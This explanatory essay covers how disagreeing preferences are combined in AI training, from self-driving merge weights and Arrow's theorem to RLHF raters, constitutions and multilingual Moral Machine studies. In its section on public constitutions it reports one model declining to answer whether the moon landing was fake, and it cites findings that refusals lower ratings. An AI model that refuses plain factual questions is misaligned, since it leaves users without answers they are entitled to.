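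A test of the method used people's ratings of four coffees, with one simulated comparison per person. For the worst-served group, the best single coffee was 1.08 times as good as the method's result and 1.28 times as good as Nash learning's.

Personal rewards suit choices like coffee, which affect only the user. A merge also affects the driver behind, who isn't the car's user and may never have answered a question about their preferences. If every passenger prefers the early gap, a personal reward scores perfectly on Brodkey and colleagues' measure, however hard other drivers have to brake. Adding the other drivers as a group would not solve this, because the car can't take both the early gap for the passenger and the late one for the driver behind.

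Wojtowicz and colleagues show how to cap the harm that including one person's preferences does to another. Someone would still have to set the cap, but a company could then use it to let passengers adjust their car's driving within limits, provided it had also surveyed the people outside the car.

### What the impossibility theorems rule out

All these methods have some unattractive feature, and Arrow's impossibility theorem is often taken to mean that this is inevitable. The theorem concerns rules that turn any possible set of individual rankings of three or more options into one collective ranking. It proves that no such rule can meet all of these conditions:

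- If everyone prefers A to B, the collective ranking puts A above B.
- The collective order of A and B depends only on how people rank those two.
- No single person always gets their way.

The Borda count breaks the second condition, which is why adding the option of waiting changed the winner.

Majority voting on each pair can produce circular preferences. Suppose a third of people rank the options early, late, wait; a third late, wait, early; and a third wait, early, late. Two thirds then prefer early to late, two thirds late to wait, and two thirds wait to early. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) shows that no reward can represent such a cycle, since each option would need a higher number than the next. Pooled fitting gives all three options the same reward, so the cycle looks like a tie.

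*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a proof that cycles in majority preferences become almost certain in large problems with very varied preferences. Driving preferences may be more orderly. If people disagree about a single number, such as k, and each person likes a value less the further it is from their own favourite, majority preferences contain no cycles and the median favourite wins.

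The three people who disagreed about the cyclist wanted k to be 0.5, 1 and 3. The median is 1, and it stays at 1 even if the third person exaggerates and demands 30. The average would jump from 1.5 to 10.5, and the car would no longer move over. The median is a good way to settle one disputed weight, though it ignores how strongly people feel. It is much less helpful for ten weights at once, because taking the median of each could produce a style of driving that nobody wants.

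Arrow's theorem also applies only to rules that use rankings. A rule that averages utilities can meet all three conditions if the second is restated in terms of people's utilities for the two options. John Harsanyi proved that a collective preference that meets some standard conditions has to be a weighted sum of individual utilities, and Wojtowicz and colleagues rely on this result. But his theorem doesn't determine the weights, and utilities inferred from comparisons can't be compared between people, since the 6 units in the merging example show only how consistently the frightened group would choose.

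Even given the theorem, designers have no good reason to accept a reward that ranks B above A when everyone prefers A. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that standard fitting can produce this result when the reward is a weighted sum of features. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) explains that it does not happen when the reward can take any value for each option. Designers can also avoid it by averaging weights fitted to each person, because if everyone's weights favour A, the average does too. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) presents a fitting method that breaks the unanimity and majority conditions less often than the standard one.

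### Deciding by a fair procedure

Calculation cannot settle whether to use the average, the median or a floor for the worst-off, because each gives priority to different people. One response is to decide by a procedure that the losing side could still accept. A regulator might publish the proposed weights, hear from people inside and outside the cars, give reasons for its choice, and review it after a fixed period. Cyclists who thought the cars passed too close could appeal, and the regulator would have to answer them.

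The best argument for using an open procedure to set how much influence each person has is that companies already set it without one. Wojtowicz and colleagues observe that a company sets people's influence when it decides who labels its data, and that setting floors and weights openly also gives power to whoever sets them. If a company hires mostly young urban contractors to compare how a self-driving car merges, they have more say over the car's behaviour than the pensioners it merges in front of. An open procedure would at least let the pensioners find this out and object.

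A procedure also has to combine opinions, so it can run into the same problems. When a committee votes on three merging styles, majorities can prefer the first to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. The chair can also influence the result by choosing which styles to put to the vote. People can disagree about who should sit on the committee as much as they disagree about k. A fair process can also reach an unfair result, for instance if a majority of drivers votes to put most of the risk on cyclists. This is a reason to set some limits in advance, such as a maximum risk for each person, though those limits also need to be justified.

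In practice, appeals suit someone with a serious injury and a lawyer better than 10,000 drivers who each had to brake a little and don't have enough reason to complain. A regulator would have to collect evidence of such small harms itself. Appeals also come too late for whoever was hurt first, and a car has to make decisions before any hearing takes place, so it needs a provisional weight from its first day on the road.

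## Contested behaviour in language-model assistants

More than a billion people use chat assistants, and they disagree about what a good answer is. Someone who asks whether abortion is wrong might want an opinion, a fair account of both sides, or only the legal and medical facts. Someone who shares a bad poem might want blunt criticism or encouragement. People disagree about refusals too, so training the assistant to refuse awkward requests doesn't avoid the problem.

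### How raters' judgements become a reward

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters choose between several answers to the same prompt. Developers then fit a reward model to these choices and train the assistant to score highly on it. Each step involves a decision that people could dispute.

| Step | What the developers decide | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Collect prompts | Which questions matter | Coding tasks or questions about religion |
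| Generate answers | Which views the raters can pick | Whether a grieving user's options include a religious one |
| Write instructions | What "better" means | Whether blunt criticism is honest or rude |
| Hire raters | Whose judgement counts | English-speaking contractors or a national sample |
| Fit the reward model | How to combine raters who disagree | Pooling all the answers |
| Train the assistant | Whether everyone gets the same behaviour | One level of bluntness for all users |

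The instructions given to raters can matter as much as who the raters are. Suppose a user asks for a speech in favour of halving immigration. Raters will choose the speech alone if they are told to reward doing what the user asked, a speech that adds the opposing case if they are told to reward balance, and a refusal if they are told to penalise political persuasion. The reward model then learns the company's policy as if it were the raters' own preference. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, avoided this by giving participants no guidelines on what makes an answer good.

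The number of raters can be small. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) reports that one well-known dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness contains 169,352 comparisons from only 115 people, an average of nearly 1,500 each.

### Who prefers which answers

For PRISM, Kirk and colleagues recruited 1,500 English speakers born in 75 countries and had them talk to 21 language models in late 2023. They asked each participant to hold two conversations about anything, two about something important to them, and two about something controversial in their community. Up to four models answered each conversation's opening message, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect".

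In PRISM, model rankings depended on where the participants came from. Compared with the overall ranking, Google's PaLM 2 fell four places among Americans, a small Llama model fell seven places in Asia, and a small Mistral model rose seven places in Africa. Rankings also varied by topic, and one model did very well on controversial subjects but not in ordinary conversation. However, samples of 100 people gave noisy rankings in which the top ten models were hard to tell apart. PRISM has at most a few hundred people from each region, so some of these shifts could be due to chance.

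The evidence for disagreement between individuals is stronger. An American participant shown the most popular model alongside three random others would choose it only 45% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. People who asked the same question, such as whether God exists, also rated answers differently.

Kirk and colleagues also simulated small groups choosing one model for everyone. Groups of 10 were more likely than groups of 100 to pick a model that suited the American sample poorly. Groups of 100 white Americans seemed to choose slightly better for the whole sample than representative groups of 100 did, but their choices left non-white Americans worse off.

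Some of this disagreement is about style. Longer answers, numbered lists and a closing question raised the ratings, while line breaks lowered them. Disclaimers such as "As an AI, I don't have personal opinions" also lowered them, and outright refusals lowered them more. Together these features explained only 6% of the variation in ratings. The other 94% can't all be attributed to values, because the models also differed in accuracy and people used the slider differently.

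Participants mostly agreed that factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness were important, giving them average ratings between 86 and 89 on a scale from 0 to 100. Their ratings of how important it was for an assistant to reflect their values averaged 54 and varied widely.

Zhang and colleagues, most of them at Meta, separated values from style more directly by preparing answers that differed in values. They surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel recommendations, each with four possible answers. One was balanced, two were at opposite ends of a scale of values, and the fourth was a Llama model's usual answer. The main analysis used two scales, one from traditional to secular values and the other from economic and physical security to self-expression.

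In all five countries, people's average choices clustered around the balanced answers, but a substantial share leaned clearly towards each of the four combinations of values. When 21 language models answered the same prompts in English, nearly all leaned towards secular values and self-expression. Only 41% of the participants leaned at least as far towards both as the least extreme model did. The models leaned the same way in French, Italian and Portuguese, though less strongly, and in Hindi some moved towards traditional values.

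This uniformity also affects any reward that developers learn from the models' answers. When a typical model wrote four answers to a prompt, at least one expressed traditional values only 15% of the time. Suppose 1,000 raters each rate one set of four answers, and 400 of them would prefer a traditional answer. Only about 60 of those 400 would see one, so the other 340 could not record their preference, and hiring a more varied group of raters would not fix this.

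Asking the model for four answers "that represent diverse values" raised the share of sets with a traditional answer from 15% to 60%. Zhang and colleagues used this method to build Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. Two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. At least ten people rated each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can measure disagreement about a single prompt instead of guessing it from pooled data.

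Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *PLURAL*, object that both datasets mostly record preferences between generic answers, without isolating the values behind them. They took 100 people from each of 20 countries in a long-running international survey of values, and used language models to turn their survey answers into about 500,000 imagined comparisons between chat responses.

A program could identify which of five countries a person came from with 89% accuracy using the survey answers and 78% using the imagined comparisons, compared with 20% by guessing. Many small differences together can identify a country, so these figures don't mean that the countries disagree sharply on any one question. PLURAL also contains no real choices between chat responses. A person who said in the survey that religion matters a great deal may still want help with a spreadsheet without any mention of religion.

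Other studies found little difference between groups. *Exploring Human Perceptions of AI Responses* (2025) found that 66.8% of the time people preferred an answer that had gone through a step to reduce risks, with no significant effect of location or language. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) reports 23,000 judgements about how to act in everyday situations, and demographic groups favoured each trait at similar rates. These results are compatible with Zhang and colleagues' survey, where people disagreed widely within every country. A separate assistant for each country would therefore leave much of the disagreement unresolved.

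Many disagreements about style don't need a common answer. Each user can choose how bluntly an assistant criticises their poems, for example, because the choice mostly affects that user. Targeted political messages also affect the people who receive them, so one user's preference can't settle whether an assistant should write them.

### Written principles with a model as judge

When human raters choose between answers, their choices don't record their reasons. Anthropic introduced a method called *constitutional AI* in 2022 and uses it for its assistant Claude. Developers write down principles, and a language model does some of the rating. The model reads two answers and a principle, such as an instruction to choose the less harmful response, and picks one. Its choices then train the assistant much as human choices would.

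OpenAI published a first draft of its Model Spec in May 2024. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024) presents the document as a way for people to understand and discuss the practical choices behind a model's behaviour. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* adds that the company uses it internally as a shared framework for training and evaluation.

A *rule-based reward* uses narrower statements. A grading model might check whether an answer declines the request, apologises or lectures the user, and a formula turns the results into a score. If declining a dangerous request adds 2 points and lecturing subtracts 1, a refusal with a lecture scores 1. This is a weighted sum like the merging car's, and somebody has to decide how many points to subtract for a lecture.

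*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that the public can understand and debate a constitution more easily than the opaque choices of hired raters. This is an advantage because a sentence about political neutrality gives critics something more definite to object to than 169,352 rater clicks do.

People can agree on the wording of a rule but disagree about what it implies. OpenAI gives the example of a line in its Model Spec under which the model should generally fulfil requests "from any point on the opinion spectrum". The company admits that the judge could rank the same answers differently depending on how it reads this line. The judge has also learned from earlier human ratings, so those raters' preferences can still influence how it applies the new text.

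Repetition in a list of principles can give an idea more weight than anyone intended. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) note in *Collective Constitutional AI* that the word "harmless" appears six times in Anthropic's constitution at the time. In the original method, a program draws a principle at random for each comparison. If six principles in a list of 50 express the same idea, that idea will be applied in about 12% of comparisons, six times as many as an idea that appears once. Huang and colleagues removed such repetitions from their own list, but left the model to resolve conflicts between principles.

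An assistant may not follow a published principle. *C3AI* (2025) notes that researchers had not yet investigated how far a trained model follows each principle in its constitution. OpenAI does test its models against the Model Spec, though such tests depend on someone's interpretation of the text. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* reports a significant improvement in adherence over the company's best system of the previous May.

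Anthropic has since moved away from a simple list of principles, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic rewrites Claude’s guiding principles*. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) describe the new document, *Claude’s Constitution*, as a detailed account of Anthropic's intentions for Claude's values and behaviour. Anthropic uses it to generate training data and rank answers, according to Azar (2026) in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*. The constitution prohibits a few things absolutely, such as helping with biological weapons, but relies more on reasoning from principles than on rigid rules.

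This change makes it easier to see why the developers want a behaviour, but probably harder to predict the behaviour itself. A reader can work out from the prohibition how Claude should respond to a request for help with a biological weapon, but it's much less clear from general principles how blunt Claude should be about the poem.

### Asking the public

Huang and colleagues, who included researchers at Anthropic, tested whether the public could write a constitution for a chatbot. They recruited 1,002 American adults who matched the population in age, gender, income and region, but they excluded people who had never heard of generative AI. Participants proposed 1,127 statements about how the chatbot should behave and cast 38,252 votes. After the researchers removed duplicates and unusable proposals, 275 statements remained.

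A program sorted the voters into two groups with different patterns of opinion, one of 708 people and one of 386. It then scored each statement by multiplying the groups' rates of agreement:

score = share of group A that agrees × share of group B that agrees

The researchers kept statements that scored at least about 0.72. A statement that 86% of each group supported would score 0.74 and pass. One that 99% of the larger group and 50% of the smaller group supported would score 0.50 and fail, even though 82% of all voters agreed with it.

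*Alignment as Jurisprudence* describes the process as a kind of majority rule, but the formula protects the smaller group better than an ordinary vote. It also removes statements that divide the groups, so the resulting constitution gives the least guidance on the most contested questions. Most of the statements were not very divisive to begin with, and the median gap between agreement and disagreement was 75 percentage points.

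About half of the ideas in the public's constitution overlapped with Anthropic's. The public put more emphasis on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility for people with disabilities, and more often described what the assistant should do than what it should avoid. Huang and colleagues then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less social bias on all nine dimensions of a standard test, and the two models did about equally well on mathematics and language tasks.

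The principles also affected which questions the model refused to answer. When asked whether the moon landing was fake, the public's model explained the evidence that it was real, while the other model declined to answer. But the public's model seems to have declined more often on a test of political opinions. Both results are consistent with an emphasis on objectivity, which favours answering when the evidence is clear and declining when people disagree about values.

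OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) surveyed a more international group of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, all of whom could read English and about a third of whom lived in the United States. Each participant ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts and explained their choices. A language model then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec.

On average, people agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. Most of the disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80% figure is an imperfect measure of support for the Model Spec. The ranking model's training included data on human preferences, so its rankings might have matched people's fairly often even without the Spec. OpenAI could test this by having the same model rank the answers without it.

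OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed changes in two ways. In one, a reasoning model looked for patterns, drafted new wording and tested whether it improved agreement with the participants. In the other, a researcher read the responses and proposed changes. The researcher noticed, for example, that people would want the assistant to pick up on indirect signs of suicidal intent, a preference the automated method missed.

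OpenAI adopted some proposals, postponed others and rejected the rest on principle or because they were impractical. It gave reasons for caution, such as the risk of large-scale political persuasion, that participants had little cause to consider when judging one prompt at a time. These reasons are serious, but participants could not respond to them, and OpenAI did not ask them whether the final wording matched what they meant. The public could therefore influence the text, but OpenAI made the final decisions.

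*Chain of Alignment* (2024) proposes that the public say what it wants and experts work out which rules would achieve it. This is sensible for questions such as how to respond to someone in distress, where most people share the aim but few know what helps. It is less useful for abortion or immigration, where people disagree about the aim.

By 2026 public input was still mostly advisory. OpenAI says it is investing in more exercises like its 2025 study. The acknowledgements in Claude's new constitution name Anthropic colleagues and external reviewers, and list several Claude models among the contributors, but don't mention a public survey or vote.

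### Moral Machine dilemmas in 107 languages

A company could try to have the assistant supply local values, since a language model is trained on text from all over the world. Researchers have tested this with dilemmas from the Moral Machine, which collected people's answers from many countries.

Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems*, translated 460 dilemmas into 107 languages and gave them to 19 models, presenting the two options in both orders. They calculated how often each model spared, for example, the young over the old, and compared these rates with human ones from 130 countries. Only three models, all from the Llama family, came within about 25 percentage points of the human rates, averaged across attributes.

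GPT-4o Mini, the worst match to human preferences, was usually far more one-sided than people are, and always spared humans over pets. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a review, likewise describes models' moral preferences as exaggerated versions of human ones. Part of the exaggeration in Jin and colleagues' study could come from its settings, which made models always give their most probable answer. A model that put a 75% probability on saving a child would save the child every time.

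The models' choices varied with the language, but not clearly along cultural lines. Jin and colleagues grouped languages by the choices of Llama 3.1 70B, the model whose choices were closest to people's. English was grouped with Finnish and Chinese, while German and Italian were in another group. In the human data, Taiwan is in a different group from North America and much of Europe. Machine translation may account for some of the variation, though the researchers checked a sample of the translations.

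Larger models come closer to people on average. Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, tested 75 model configurations, most of them released in 2024 or 2025, on up to 10,000 dilemmas each. The distance between a model's nine effects and the human ones shrank with the model's size:

distance ∝ size^(−0.10)

A model ten times as large is about 21% closer to people, and halving the distance takes a model about 1,000 times as large. Models that reason at length before answering were also closer, particularly the smaller ones. Among models of similar size, newer ones were not measurably closer than older ones.

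Takemoto compared the models with the pooled answers of all players, most of them from Western countries, so the result doesn't show that larger models reproduce differences between countries. A model that matched the worldwide average in every language would show none of those differences.

Studies of broader moral questions suggest that models flatten or distort national differences. Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) compared a model's answers in several languages with national surveys of values. The answers varied by language but did not preserve the moral differences between countries, and they matched rich Western populations best. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) tested 13 open models in six languages. The models generally matched human judgements best when prompted in English, even when the judgements came from Chinese sources.

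In *CCD-Bench* (2025), 17 models chose between answers that reflected the values of different world regions. They favoured answers from Nordic and Germanic Europe, and picked those from Eastern Europe and from the Middle East and North Africa less than 6% of the time on average. *Scientists tested AI's moral compass* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study in which language models asked to estimate people's values overestimated the moral concerns of Western countries and underestimated those of others.

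A developer can reduce this distortion. Agarwal and colleagues trained separate versions of a small Llama model on PLURAL's data for five countries, which brought its answers up to 27.7% closer to the countries' cultural profiles than strong alternatives did. In India, Brazil and Japan, 176 people judged the adapted answers more typical of their country's values. But the researchers did not ask them whether they wanted such answers. A Brazilian who disagrees with most Brazilians about abortion might well prefer the original model.

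An assistant can also leave the decision to a person. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) let six models, including the recent Qwen3.5 and Llama 4, pass Moral Machine dilemmas to a human, and they did so in 68% to 100% of cases. This is reasonable when someone is available to decide, as when an assistant helps a hospital rank patients. It would not help a car whose brakes have failed, and most people who ask an assistant about abortion expect an answer.
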